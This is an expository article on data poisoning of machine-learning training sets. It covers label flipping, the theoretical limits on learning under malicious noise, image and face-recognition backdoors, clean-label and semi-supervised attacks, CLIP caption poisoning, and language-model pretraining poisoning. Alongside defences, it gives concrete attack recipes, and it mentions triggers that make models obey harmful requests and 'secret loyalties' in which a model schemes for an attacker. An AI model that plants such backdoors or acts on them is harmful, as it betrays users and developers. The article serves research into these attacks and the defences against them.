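# Data poisoning of AI training sets, and whether alignment research can assume trusted labels

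## What data poisoning is and where training data comes from

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine learning model's training data to make the model behave as an attacker wants. Models learn patterns from examples, so anyone who can add or alter training examples has some influence over those patterns, even without breaking into the developer's computers or touching the model itself. The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from a taxonomy maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its latest edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples.

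Data poisoning is older than today's AI systems. Researchers built the first known poisoning attack in 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. A 2008 attack on spam filters shows clearly how poisoning works. Researchers wrote spam full of words that also occur in ordinary mail, and the filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and began to discard legitimate messages.

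Few cases of data poisoning have been documented outside the laboratory. Vassilev and colleagues describe three. In 2016 Twitter users took less than 24 hours to corrupt Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, and Microsoft withdrew it. At about the same time, spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to try to retrain its filter. Someone also submitted slightly varied samples of one ransomware family to make VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, misclassify that family. All three systems kept learning from public input after release, so attackers could influence their training. Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires some control over training. That judgement applies better to a classifier trained on a company's private records than to a language model trained on the public web. Vassilev and colleagues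 also describe the scale and diversity of web data as a large attack surface.

### Label errors, adversarial examples and prompt injection

Training data contains mistakes even without an attacker. A hurried annotator marks an abusive comment as harmless, or two annotators read an ambiguous instruction differently. This accidental label noise can produce exactly the same wrong label as an attack, and inspecting that one example will not reveal which it was. But an attacker chooses errors for their effect and can adapt them when the developer installs a filter. Accidental errors also tend to be spread across the data, where correct labels on similar examples outweigh them, while an attacker can put every wrong label in the same place. If one label in a hundred is wrong at random, the model usually loses little accuracy, but the same number of wrong labels on one narrow kind of input may determine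 how the model treats that input. Accidental errors can be concentrated too, because annotators who share a blind spot will err in the same direction and the model will learn it from them.

An adversarial example is an input that someone alters after training has ended. In one well-known demonstration, researchers made an image classifier misread road signs by putting black and white stickers on them, without changing the model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, distinguish poisoning, which requires access to the training set, from adversarial examples, which require access only to the inputs at the time of use. A backdoor is learned behaviour that stays hidden until a particular feature, the trigger, appears in the input. The attacker plants the behaviour during training and later activates it with the trigger. According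 to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training data and test data.

Prompt injection also leaves the model unchanged. The attacker hides instructions in material that a deployed model reads while it works, such as an email or a web page. The attack succeeds because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it should process as text in the same channel. Deleting the page ends the effect, whereas a poisoned model keeps its learned behaviour after the poisoned page has gone offline. The same page can be poison when a crawler collects it for a training set and an injection when an assistant opens it. Researchers also speak of "poisoning" the knowledge base of a retrieval-augmented system, which looks up documents and passes them to the model along with the question, although no training takes place.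 Vassilev and colleagues classify that attack as prompt injection.

### From web text to a finished assistant

A label is someone's judgement of the right output for a training example. Developers build a language model in stages, and labels take a different form at each.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Nobody labels this text, because the model's target is whatever token comes next. Anyone who writes a web page that ends up in the corpus therefore supplies both the text and the answers the model should learn from it. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) may need 11 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget. Developers collect text on this scale from a wide range of internet sources, and there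 is too much to read in full.

Pretraining yields a model that continues text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually starts with demonstrations. Each demonstration pairs a prompt with a response of the kind the developer wants, and that response is the label. Developers often obtain such data from outside contractors. Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that adversaries could infiltrate these contractors, but add that researchers have studied the feasibility of this route less well.

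Developers next collect preference comparisons, in which a labeller sees two or more responses to one prompt and picks the best. The developer trains a separate reward model to predict these choices. The main model then generates new responses, and the developer adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The labeller's choices affect the main model only through the reward model, so an attacker who corrupts the comparisons corrupts the reward model, which scores far more responses than any labeller saw.

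For tasks with checkable results, mainly mathematics and programming, developers can use a program in place of the reward model. The program compares the model's final answer with a reference answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and returns a pass or a fail, which serves as the label. No person judges each response, but somebody wrote the problem, the reference answer and the tests, and a planted flaw in any of these can produce a wrong label each time the task comes up.

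| Stage | What counts as the label | Who can write to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | None; the next token serves as the target | Anyone whose text the developer collects, above all authors and editors of public web pages |
| Demonstrations | The response that the model should imitate | Staff, contractors, suppliers of outside datasets |
| Preference comparisons | The choice between responses | Whoever makes the comparisons, and whoever writes the prompts |
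| Automatically checked rewards | The pass or fail verdict | Authors of the problems, reference answers and tests |

Developers generally have the least control over where the data comes from in the first row. Vassilev and colleagues reproduce a diagram of how InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, was trained, which marks raw internet data as low quality and human-written post-training data as high quality. These ratings describe the content, which can be good on average even if a few contributors are dishonest. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that instruction data and human feedback may come from a large number of participants. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on covert tampering with advanced AI models, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name both pretraining and post-training data as the primary routes of attack.

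### What the attacker wants, knows and controls

Poisoning attacks usually pursue one of three goals. General degradation, which NIST calls availability poisoning, lowers a model's overall performance until people can no longer rely on it. The 2008 attack on spam filters was of this type. It is the easiest to notice because accuracy on routine tests falls. A targeted attack aims to affect only a few inputs that the attacker chose in advance, as with the ransomware family at VirusTotal. A backdoor ties the unwanted behaviour to a trigger, such as a phrase in a text or a small patch in an image. Souly and colleagues give examples of a phrase that makes a model produce gibberish and another that makes it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

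After a targeted attack, the attacker only has to wait for the chosen input to come up. A backdoor requires someone to include the trigger in an input to the deployed model, but the same trigger can work on inputs the attacker never foresaw. Both are hard to detect with ordinary testing. The handful of failures from a targeted attack barely changes average accuracy, and a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger is unlikely to test an input that contains it.

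This scheme fits language models less well. For generative systems, Vassilev and colleagues add a further aim, misuse enablement, in which the attacker wants to get round the developer's restrictions on the model's outputs, for example by using a backdoor trigger. Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks more coarsely into sabotage, which degrades a model, and subversion, which makes it advance the attacker's interests. They count a systematic political slant as subversion. Such a slant fits none of the usual goals well because it needs no trigger, affects a wide range of answers and may not lower test scores. Banerjee and Aarne rate it the least worrying form of subversion because standard evaluations can detect it fairly easily. They place "secret loyalties" at the other extreme, where a model schemes for an attacker across many situations without a trigger. They expect these only from more capable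 models than those available when they wrote.

Attackers also differ in what they know. Researchers call an attack white-box when the attacker knows the whole system, including the training data and the model's design, and black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing beyond what a user can see. Gray-box attacks lie in between, where the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may hold data similar to the training set. Someone who posts text on the web hoping a developer will collect it is close to the black-box end, so a white-box success in the laboratory is weak evidence about what that person could do. White-box attacks are still the right test for a defence, because a defence should hold against the best-informed opponent. Attackers can also make up for some of what they don't know by crafting poison against a substitute model and then using it against the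 real target.

An attacker may control training examples without controlling their labels, which Vassilev and colleagues call the label limit. Their realistic example is malware detection, where attackers can submit files to a threat intelligence platform, but anti-virus signatures or another process outside the submitter's control determine which files are labeled malicious. Poisoning under this limit is a clean-label attack, in which every poisoned example has a label that an inspector would accept as correct. An attacker who can edit the model's parameters directly needs neither examples nor labels. NIST calls this model poisoning, and secure labels don't protect against it.

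### Share and count

The poison budget is the amount of training data the attacker controls. Researchers state it either as a share of the training set or as a number of examples. The two are interchangeable for a dataset of fixed size, but as a dataset grows, a fixed number of examples becomes a smaller share of it.

In a set of 1,000 demonstrations, 250 poisoned documents would make up a quarter of the data, but in pretraining they make up a tiny fraction. Souly and colleagues used poisoned documents that averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. They gave each model about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the text for their smallest model, which has 600 million parameters, and 0.00016% for their largest, which has 13 billion. In a corpus of 11 trillion tokens, the share would be about 0.000004%.

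Earlier work on pretraining assumed that attackers control a fixed percentage of the corpus, 0.1% in one case, so the number of poisoned documents grows with the corpus. With documents of the same length, 0.1% comes to about 7,000 documents for the 600-million-parameter model, about 155,000 for the 13-billion-parameter model and about 6.5 million for the corpus of 11 trillion tokens. If an attack needs a fixed share, growth protects large models, because hardly anyone can place millions of documents. But in Souly and colleagues' experiments with simple backdoors, success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share. When that holds, a larger corpus helps the attacker by offering more places to insert the same few pages.

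Whether to measure poisoning by the number of poisoned examples or by their share of the training data depends on the attacker. A person who writes web pages by hand can produce only so many documents. A dishonest contractor who supplies one in twenty of the preference labels can poison up to that share, so the number of labels they can poison grows whenever the developer orders more data.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, often assume that at least one source of labels is safe from attackers. That could be true of the malware platform. But pretraining text has no labels to secure, and in post-training someone still chooses the prompts, problems and responses that are labeled. How much safer is a model if its labels are secure but the rest of its training data is not?

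## How wrong labels change what a model learns

The most direct way for an attacker to poison a model is to write its training labels. In the simplest such attack, label flipping, the attacker changes the labels on some training inputs but leaves the inputs unchanged. Secure labels would prevent any harm from this attack.

A simple spam filter might give every word a weight, add up the weights of the words in a message, and mark the message as spam if the total is above zero. During training, a program scores each message and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which measures how far the filter's outputs are from the labels. Training on a spam message that contains the word "loan" raises that word's weight. If an attacker relabels the message as legitimate, training on it lowers the weight instead, even though the program is working correctly in both cases.

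One flip has little effect, because the other messages containing the word outweigh it. Suppose 40 of 10,000 training messages name a particular lender, and 30 of these are spam and 10 are legitimate. An attacker who flips 11 of the 30 spam labels leaves 19 messages labelled spam and 21 labelled legitimate, so the lender's name becomes slight evidence that a message is legitimate. Eleven random flips would probably change none of the 40 labels. Even 1,000 random flips, a tenth of all the labels, would leave about 28 of the 40 labelled spam and 12 labelled legitimate.

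The attacker can also pick the examples with the most influence. Under the logistic loss, a common choice for such filters, a message that the filter already classifies correctly and with confidence hardly moves the weights. If the attacker flips its label, the same confident prediction counts as an error, and the message moves the weights about as much as a single example can. Li and colleagues describe label flipping as a way to degrade a model's overall performance, but the lender example shows that it can also be used for a targeted attack.

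Random label errors matter less as the dataset grows. For some kinds of rule, efficient algorithms can become as accurate as the developer likes at any rate of random errors below one half. Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, credit this result to Angluin and Laird and show that it depends on having examples of both classes. If an algorithm learning to filter spam receives only examples labelled as spam, the rate of random errors it can tolerate falls from almost one half to roughly the error rate the developer will accept in the finished filter.

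### Poisoning as one optimisation problem inside another

The developer chooses parameters to fit the data, and the attacker chooses data to influence the parameters. Write D(P) for the training set after the attacker has made a set of changes P. The two problems are then:

- Developer: θ(P) = the parameters θ that minimise the sum of L(F(x; θ), z) over all examples (x, z) in D(P)
- Attacker: choose P, within the poison budget, to maximise S(θ(P))

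Here x is an input, z its label, F the model and L the loss on one example. S is the attacker's score for the trained model, such as the share of the lender's messages that get through the filter. Researchers call this a bilevel problem because the attacker can't set θ directly and has to predict which θ the developer's training will produce for each possible P. In label flipping, P may change only the labels z. Other attackers may add examples or alter inputs.

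The score S can combine several aims. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), one of the first works on backdoors in neural networks, sets two requirements for the attacker. The model must reach the accuracy the user demands on clean test data, or the user will reject it, and it must give the attacker's chosen output whenever the trigger is present.

Attackers can rarely solve the outer problem exactly. There are more than 10^36 ways to choose 11 labels out of 10,000, and the attacker would have to train a model to score each one. (Some defences can still prove that no set of flips up to a given size would change a particular prediction.) The inner problem is also hard, and Gu and colleagues note that developers solve it only approximately for neural networks. Attackers therefore estimate how a change in the data will move the parameters, or they use a simple recipe, as in the backdoor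 attacks of 2017, and test whether it works.

### When accurate learning becomes impossible

Theorists have separately studied how much data an attacker must control before no algorithm can learn accurately. Leslie Valiant introduced the standard mathematical model of learning from examples in 1984 and added an attacker to it in 1985. In his model, the learner receives random inputs labeled by an unknown correct rule. The learner must, with high probability, produce a rule whose error, the share of new inputs of the same kind that it mislabels, is below some chosen ε. In the malicious-error version, each example has a probability η of coming from an attacker, who may supply any input with any label. The attacker knows the correct rule and the learner's internal state and has unlimited computing power.

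Kearns and Li proved that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the attacker's share of the training examples, η, reaches ε/(1+ε). A simplified version of their argument uses two candidate rules for a spam filter. The rules agree on everything except one newsletter, which makes up a share ε of all mail. Rule A treats it as spam and rule B as legitimate. If A is correct, honest copies of the newsletter labelled as spam make up a share (1−η)ε of the training data. The attacker sends only copies labelled as legitimate, which make up a share η. If B is correct, the attacker does the reverse. The two labels are equally common when η = (1−η)ε, or η = ε/(1+ε). The learner then receives the same mixture of data whichever rule is correct, so more data doesn't help. However it classifies the newsletter, its error is ε in one of the two cases. An attacker with a larger share can produce the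 same mixture by sending honest examples part of the time.

With ε at 10%, the limit is about 9.1%. Of 1,000 training examples, 909 are honest, and about 91 of those are copies of the newsletter. The attacker supplies the other 91, which are also copies of the newsletter but have the opposite label, so the learner has about 91 examples supporting each rule.

Now suppose the attacker can't add examples but can flip labels among 1,000 honest ones. About 100 of these are copies of the newsletter, and flipping the labels on 50 of them produces a tie. This takes fewer examples than inserting new ones because each flip removes a correct vote as well as adding a wrong one. An attacker limited to insertions could match one flip with two insertions, the first to cancel the honest example and the second to outvote it. Fifty flips therefore have the same effect as 100 insertions, which would again make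 up 9.1% of the resulting 1,100 examples. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this two-for-one equivalence in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, for algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs of examples.

Work on a stronger attacker gives the same figure of 50. *PAC learning with nasty noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 2002) studies an attacker who can inspect the whole sample and replace examples of their choice with anything. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) reports that if a learner must give one fixed answer for each input, the best error it can guarantee against this "nasty" attacker is 2η, where η is the fraction of the data the attacker controls. Control of 5% of the data, or 50 examples in 1,000, can therefore force an error of 10%. The limit is the same when the attacker can change only labels, so in the worst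 case, the ability to rewrite inputs as well gives an attacker no advantage against such learners.

| What the attacker can do to a share η of the data | Best guaranteed error, fixed answers | Best guaranteed error, randomised answers | Examples in 1,000 that force a 10% error with fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert examples in randomly assigned places | η/(1−η) | half of η/(1−η) | 91 |
| Flip the labels of chosen examples | 2η | η | 50 |
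| Replace chosen examples entirely | 2η | 1.5η | 50 |

The third column is Blanc's result. A filter that classifies the disputed newsletter by coin toss gets it wrong half the time whichever rule is correct, so its error is 5% instead of a possible 10%. Kearns and Li stated that their limit also held for rules that answer at random, but Blanc shows that it doesn't. With randomised answers, control over inputs does help the attacker, raising the lowest achievable error from η to 1.5η. Blanc shows that a learner that also has a clean sample of unlabelled inputs can get back to η, so trustworthy inputs help even when the labels are corrupt.

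An attacker's gain from choosing which examples to spoil depends on the learning problem. Blanc and colleagues found that an efficient algorithm for the malicious model can be turned into one for the nasty model with a modest increase in error, if the original algorithm works for every distribution of inputs. For algorithms designed for one known distribution, they found no such limit on the attacker's advantage. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they constructed, for any factor r, a task that an efficient algorithm can learn under malicious noise at some rate η, but that no efficient algorithm can learn to even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at rate η/r. They built these tasks for the proof, so we can infer little from them about how large the gap would be for a spam filter.

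The limits are also worst cases. Mahloujifar (2018) points out that Kearns and Li's proof relies on both wrong labels and a carefully chosen distribution of inputs. In the newsletter example, a single input makes up a tenth of all mail. If that tenth consisted of many different messages, a learner could assign each label to half of them and again get an error of about 5%. If the attacker could send extra copies of the newsletter but someone else labelled them correctly, the copies would help the learner find the right rule.

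For poisoning, the formula matters most when the disputed inputs are rare. If the two rules differ on one input in 10,000, an attacker needs to poison only about 0.01% of the data to make them indistinguishable. A backdoor is the extreme case, because its trigger hardly ever occurs in honest data, so almost no honest examples contradict the poisoned ones. The theory doesn't give the number of poisoned examples needed to backdoor a real neural network, because the network also has to learn to rely on the trigger instead of everything else in the image. Researchers had to find that number by experiment.

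### The first backdoors in neural networks

Gu and colleagues studied attacks by an outside company hired to train a model, which can alter the training procedure as well as the data. They first attacked a network that classifies handwritten digits. They copied a random selection of training images, added a single bright pixel or a small pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and gave the copies wrong labels. In one version, they labeled every marked digit as the next digit up, so a marked 3 was labeled 4. The trained network gave the attacker's answer on more than 99% of marked test images. Its average error on unmarked images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for an honestly trained network. The attack still worked when marked images made up only 10% of the training set.

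Gu and colleagues then attacked a detector for US traffic signs, trained on a dataset of 8,612 images. The trigger was a yellow square or a picture of a bomb or flower, each about the size of a Post-it note, and they labeled every marked stop sign in the training data "speed limit". The three poisoned detectors classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a detector trained on unpoisoned data. They also stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and a poisoned detector classified a photograph of it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence.

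The backdoor partly survived retraining on clean data. When Gu and colleagues retrained a poisoned US sign detector on Swedish signs, the new detector scored 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on images containing the trigger. They widened this gap to about 23 percentage points by amplifying the neurons that respond to the trigger, though this also reduced accuracy on clean images. Amplifying neurons requires access to the model's parameters, so a dishonest trainer could do it but an attacker who only supplies data could not.

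Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, such as a dishonest member of a data collection team, who can add a few examples but knows neither the model nor the rest of the training data. They attacked a face recognition system trained on about 600,000 images of 1,283 people. In the first attack, they made five copies of one person's photograph, each with slight random noise, and labelled them with another person's name. In all ten repetitions, the trained system identified every new noisy copy of the photograph as the second person. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.50% and 97.85%, compared with 97.83% without poisoning.

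The second attack was meant to let anyone who wore a certain pair of glasses pass as the target. Chen and colleagues pasted the glasses onto photographs of various people and labeled all of these images with the target's name. With medium-sized glasses, 57 such images produced an attack success rate of around 90%. Other pairs of glasses did not trigger the backdoor. The researchers also tried to hide the trigger by making the glasses almost transparent in the training images and fully visible only during the attack. With purple sunglasses, 57 images again produced a success rate above 90%, but with large black-framed glasses the same number produced only 7.25%. Results also varied among five volunteers who wore real glasses. With 40 poisoned images, two of them fooled the system every time they wore the sunglasses, while the other three sometimes failed even with 200.

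Simple checks on the data did not find the poisoned images. Counting images per name failed because some people already had far more images than others. Chen and colleagues also removed the 5% of training images furthest from the average image, but this removed none of the poisoned ones. They then took a network trained on clean faces and retrained only its last layer on the poisoned data. This made some triggers harder to plant, but five copies of a single photograph still worked every time.

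A person who looked at the poisoned images and their labels would have had a better chance. In both studies the image visibly doesn't match its label. For example, a stop sign is labeled "speed limit", or one person's face has another person's name. Making the glasses almost transparent hides the trigger but not the wrong name. But the poisoned images are hard to find in a large dataset. An inspector who checks a random 1% of 600,000 images has about a 5% chance of seeing any of five poisoned ones, and about 44% if there are 57. Sorting the images by name first helps. Each person has about 470 images on average, so 57 poisoned ones would make up roughly a ninth of the images under the target's name. The inspector doesn't know who the target is, though, and would have to go through all 1,283 names.

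Labels from a secure source would remove the need for this search. If independent labellers relabelled every image, the attacker's images would help the developer, because a detector trained on stop signs with yellow squares, correctly labelled "stop", learns to ignore the square. But relabelling works only against attacks that need a wrong label, and researchers soon found ways to poison a model without one.

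## Poisoning a model when every label is correct

Clean-label attacks use only correct labels. The attacker chooses or alters an input so that training on it causes the model to make errors on other inputs.

### Correct labels on altered images

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how this works for images. A neural network converts an image into a list of numbers, its features, and the last layer draws a boundary between the features of one class and those of another. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have nearly the same features. Suppose an attacker wants one particular photo of a fish, the target t, to pass as a dog. The attacker starts from an ordinary photo of a dog, b, and computes a poisoned image p:

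p = the image x that minimises ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

f(x) stands for the features of x. The first term pulls the features of the poisoned image towards those of the fish, the second keeps its pixels close to the photo of the dog, and β sets the balance between them. The result still looks like a dog, so a labeller correctly labels it "dog". Training on that label moves the network's decision boundary so that the poisoned image falls on the dog side. The photo of the fish has almost the same features, so it usually falls on that side too, although the attacker never altered it.

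Shafahi and colleagues first tried this on a network in which they retrained only the last layer, as developers often do when they have little data. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image among about 1,800 training images. The attack succeeded every time, and average accuracy on the test images fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. But the test favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The last layer also had more adjustable weights than there were training images, so it could fit any one image exactly. Shafahi and colleagues say attackers can't generally expect a 100% success rate.

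The attack was harder when Shafahi and colleagues retrained every layer. They used a small network and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 training images in ten classes. With one poisoned image, the early layers learned to distinguish the poison from the target, and the attack failed. They then made about 50 poisoned images from different photos and blended a faint copy of the target into each. The network could no longer separate these images from the target, so retraining moved the target's features closer to those of the wrong class. The network then classified a chosen bird as a dog about 60% of the time.

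Later attacks relied less on favourable conditions. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu (2019) crafted poison for networks that the attacker can't inspect. *MetaPoison* (2020) approximated the bilevel problem well enough to poison networks trained from scratch. However, in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) found that the success of poisoning attacks depends heavily on the test setup and may not carry over to realistic settings.

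Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant, because if the attacker puts a trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, the network can recognise those images without it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Tsipras, Turner and Mądry (2019) added a small corner pattern to 1,250 of the 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images in a class, and the attack success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then made the images harder for a network to recognise by adding small changes computed to confuse a different network, but kept them recognisable to people. Poisoning 75 images this way (1.5% of one class and 0.15% of the training set) gave a success rate above 50% for half the classes. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned images, the network misclassified them, so it had learned to rely on the trigger. A fainter trigger required about 300 images.

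They also measured how easily an inspector could find poisoned images with wrong labels. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to rank 50,000 training images by how badly their labels fitted. About 20 of the 100 poisoned images were among the 300 with the worst fit, and their labels were obviously wrong. If the poisoned images had correct labels, a person could check every one and find no label errors.

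### Poisoning the labels that a model guesses

An attacker can also poison only the unlabelled data in semi-supervised learning, which trains a model on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The model first learns from the labelled examples, then predicts labels for the others. When its confidence in a prediction passes a threshold, it trains on that prediction as if a person had supplied the label. UDA, one of the leading methods in 2021, sets the threshold at 95%. Labels therefore spread from each labelled example to similar unlabelled ones, and from those to others.

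Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, used this process to spread a wrong label. Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photo of a dog as a bird. If they only add the photo to the unlabelled data, the model will probably guess "dog". Carlini's attack therefore also adds a series of blends between that photo and a photo of a bird from the labelled set:

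blend(α) = (1 − α) × bird photo + α × dog photo, with α rising from 0 to 1

At α = 0 the blend is the labelled photo of the bird, which the model soon classifies correctly. The next blend is almost identical, so the model predicts "bird" again, trains on that prediction and becomes more confident about the blend after it. In one training run, the model learned the labelled end of the series within ten passes through the data and began to misclassify the target at about the eightieth. The model, not a person, produced the wrong labels.

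Carlini tested the attack on CIFAR-10; SVHN, which has 604,388 photos of house numbers; and STL-10, which has 1,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled images. For CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the model received labels for only 40 images. The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded with 0.1% of the unlabelled data poisoned (about 50 images in CIFAR-10), then how many succeeded with 0.5% poisoned.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
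|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5, then 8 | 4, then 5 | 4, then 7 |
| UDA | 5, then 8 | 5, then 6 | Not tested |
| FixMatch | 7, then 8 | 7, then 8 | 6, then 8 |

Overall, 67% of attacks succeeded with 0.1% poison and 91% with 0.5%. Eight attempts are too few for small differences between the methods to mean much. Success also depended on which label the attacker wanted. In a larger experiment with shortened training, about 85% of attacks succeeded for "bird" or "cat", but only 25% for "horse".

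The attacker needs to know at least one labelled image to start the series. Carlini also tested a version that didn't require this knowledge but needed more poison. With 1% of the unlabelled data poisoned, 24 of 48 attacks produced the label the attacker wanted.

More accurate learning methods were more vulnerable. Carlini's attack rarely worked on four older methods that reached about 60% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and it worked less often on the newer methods when he made them less accurate. He suggests that better methods extract more information from unlabelled data, so they also learn more from the poison.

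Adding trusted labels protected against poisoning in some cases. When Carlini raised the number of labelled CIFAR-10 images from 40 to 4,000, successful attacks on MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight, and those on UDA fell from five to two. But seven of eight attacks on FixMatch, the most vulnerable of the three methods, succeeded at both label counts. On SVHN, the same increase made almost no difference to any method. A developer could therefore pay for many more trusted labels and still have a model that an attacker can poison through the unlabelled data.

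Carlini's attack poisons 0.1% of the unlabelled data. He compares this with a leading clean-label attack, which had to modify 1% of the labelled data to make a model misclassify a chosen CIFAR-10 image. The tenfold difference depends partly on which attack he chose. Shafahi and colleagues' attack used 50 images, also about 0.1% of CIFAR-10, though it started from an already trained network whose parameters they knew. An attacker who poisons labelled data also has to get the images past whoever labels them, whereas developers use unlabelled data to avoid paying someone to examine each item.

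### Defences for unlabelled data

Existing defences were poorly suited to this attack. Many were designed for attacks that reduce overall accuracy, which Carlini's doesn't. Developers can retrain a poisoned model on clean data, but those who use semi-supervised learning rarely have a large clean dataset. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model, but Carlini notes that it protects only against very small attacks, with fewer than about three to five poisoned examples. Paying people to examine all the unlabelled data would remove the reason for using it.

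Simple blends are easy to find because each one's pixel values lie on a straight line between those of two other images. Carlini's program found them in under ten minutes, and grouping images by similarity also exposed them. But the search for straight lines fails if the attacker uses an image generator to produce a gradual, more realistic change from one photo to the other. When Carlini tested this, nine of ten attacks succeeded with 1% of the data poisoned. An attacker could avoid the grouping method by shifting the images slightly or changing their colours.

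Carlini's main proposal is to monitor the model during training. After each pass through the data, the developer records how the model's prediction for every unlabelled image has changed. If one image influences another, a change in the prediction for the first should lead to a similar change for the second on the next pass. The prediction for an ordinary image depends on many others, but the prediction for a poisoned image depends mostly on the rest of its series. For each image, Carlini measured how much its changes differed from those of its five closest matches. In a typical run, the average difference was about 0.02 for ordinary images and 0.00003 for poisoned ones.

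This defence found all the poisoned images in Carlini's tests. It wrongly flagged no images when the attack had worked, and about 0.1% of the ordinary images when the attack had failed. The developer has to train the model twice, once to find the poison and once without it. Carlini expects future attacks to defeat this defence, since it relies on a pattern that his own attack produces.

### Backdoors in unlabelled images

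Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors through unlabelled data. They took images from the target class and covered each with a faint grid. The model guesses the right label from the picture itself. As it trains on that guess, it learns to associate the label with the grid, which is simpler than the varied features of the class.

The attack poisoned about 0.2% of the training data, or 100 images for CIFAR-10. Its success rate exceeded 80% in 14 of the 18 reported combinations of dataset and learning method, and was between about 50% and 57% in the other four. Accuracy on images without the grid hardly changed. Earlier backdoor attacks did much worse. Some relied on images from other classes, and the model didn't guess the target label for those images. Others used small triggers that random cropping often removed during training.

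Shejwalkar and colleagues tried poisoning between 0.1% and 0.5% of the training data, and the attack was less effective towards both ends of that range. With the largest amounts, the model assigned various wrong labels to some of the marked images, which weakened the link between the grid and the target class.

Trusted labels gave little protection. The success rate stayed above 70% with every number of labelled images Shejwalkar and colleagues tried. For FixMatch, further training on clean data lowered it from 88.1% to 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 97.1% to 95.2% on SVHN. They also tested the attack with ordinary supervised learning, in which every image has a label. With the grid on 0.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, all from the target class and correctly labelled, the success rate was 99.8%. It was still 88.9% when they applied strong random distortions to the images during training. Labelling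 all the unlabelled data would therefore not have stopped this attack.

### When the caption is the label

Image-caption models train on images from the web that already have captions. CLIP, an influential model from 2021, has one network for images and another for text. Training moves the output for each image closer to the output for its own caption and further from the outputs for other captions. The trained model can classify a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a cat". The caption serves as a label, but it comes from whoever published the picture.

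Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, attacked models of this type by pairing a chosen image with several false captions about an unrelated class, such as basketball. The captions had to vary because the model could otherwise fit a false pair by changing how it represents the caption instead of the image. The model gave the image the attacker's label in 40% of trials with three poisoned pairs among 3 million, and in 20% with 15 among 15 million.

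A backdoor required more poisoned data. Carlini and Terzis put a small patch on 300 different images in the dataset of 3 million and gave them captions about the target class. Poisoning this 0.01% of the data produced a success rate of about 50%. They also tested the effect of dataset size by measuring how similarly the model treated different images with the patch. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor was about equally strong in datasets of 50,000 and 3 million pairs. With only 75, it weakened once the dataset exceeded a million pairs. Larger models were also easier to backdoor, although the largest in this comparison had only about 30 million parameters.

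Attacks that pair a picture with the wrong caption are not clean-label attacks, because a person who compares the two can see that they don't match. The mismatch can also help an automated defence. According to *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2023), correctly matched pairs in the same category push the model in similar directions during training, while poisoned pairs push it in a different one. The paper's defence uses this difference to break the false association between picture and caption.

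An attacker can avoid the mismatch by leaving the captions unchanged. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tests this by adding a trigger to 1,500 images whose captions already contained the word "banana". *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes this kind of attack as the clean-label version for CLIP. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) still tests its defence against false captions, using images with a trigger and captions that name the target class, and calls this standard practice.

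### Text as its own label

In language-model pretraining, the author of a document writes both the input and the label. For a text made up of tokens w₁, w₂, …, wₙ, the model learns by reducing the following loss:

loss = −Σ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

At each position t, the preceding tokens are the input and the label is wₜ, the token the author wrote. The loss is small when the model gives wₜ a high probability. Because every token is a label, the average poisoned document in Souly and colleagues' experiments contained more than 1,600 labels, all chosen by the attacker.

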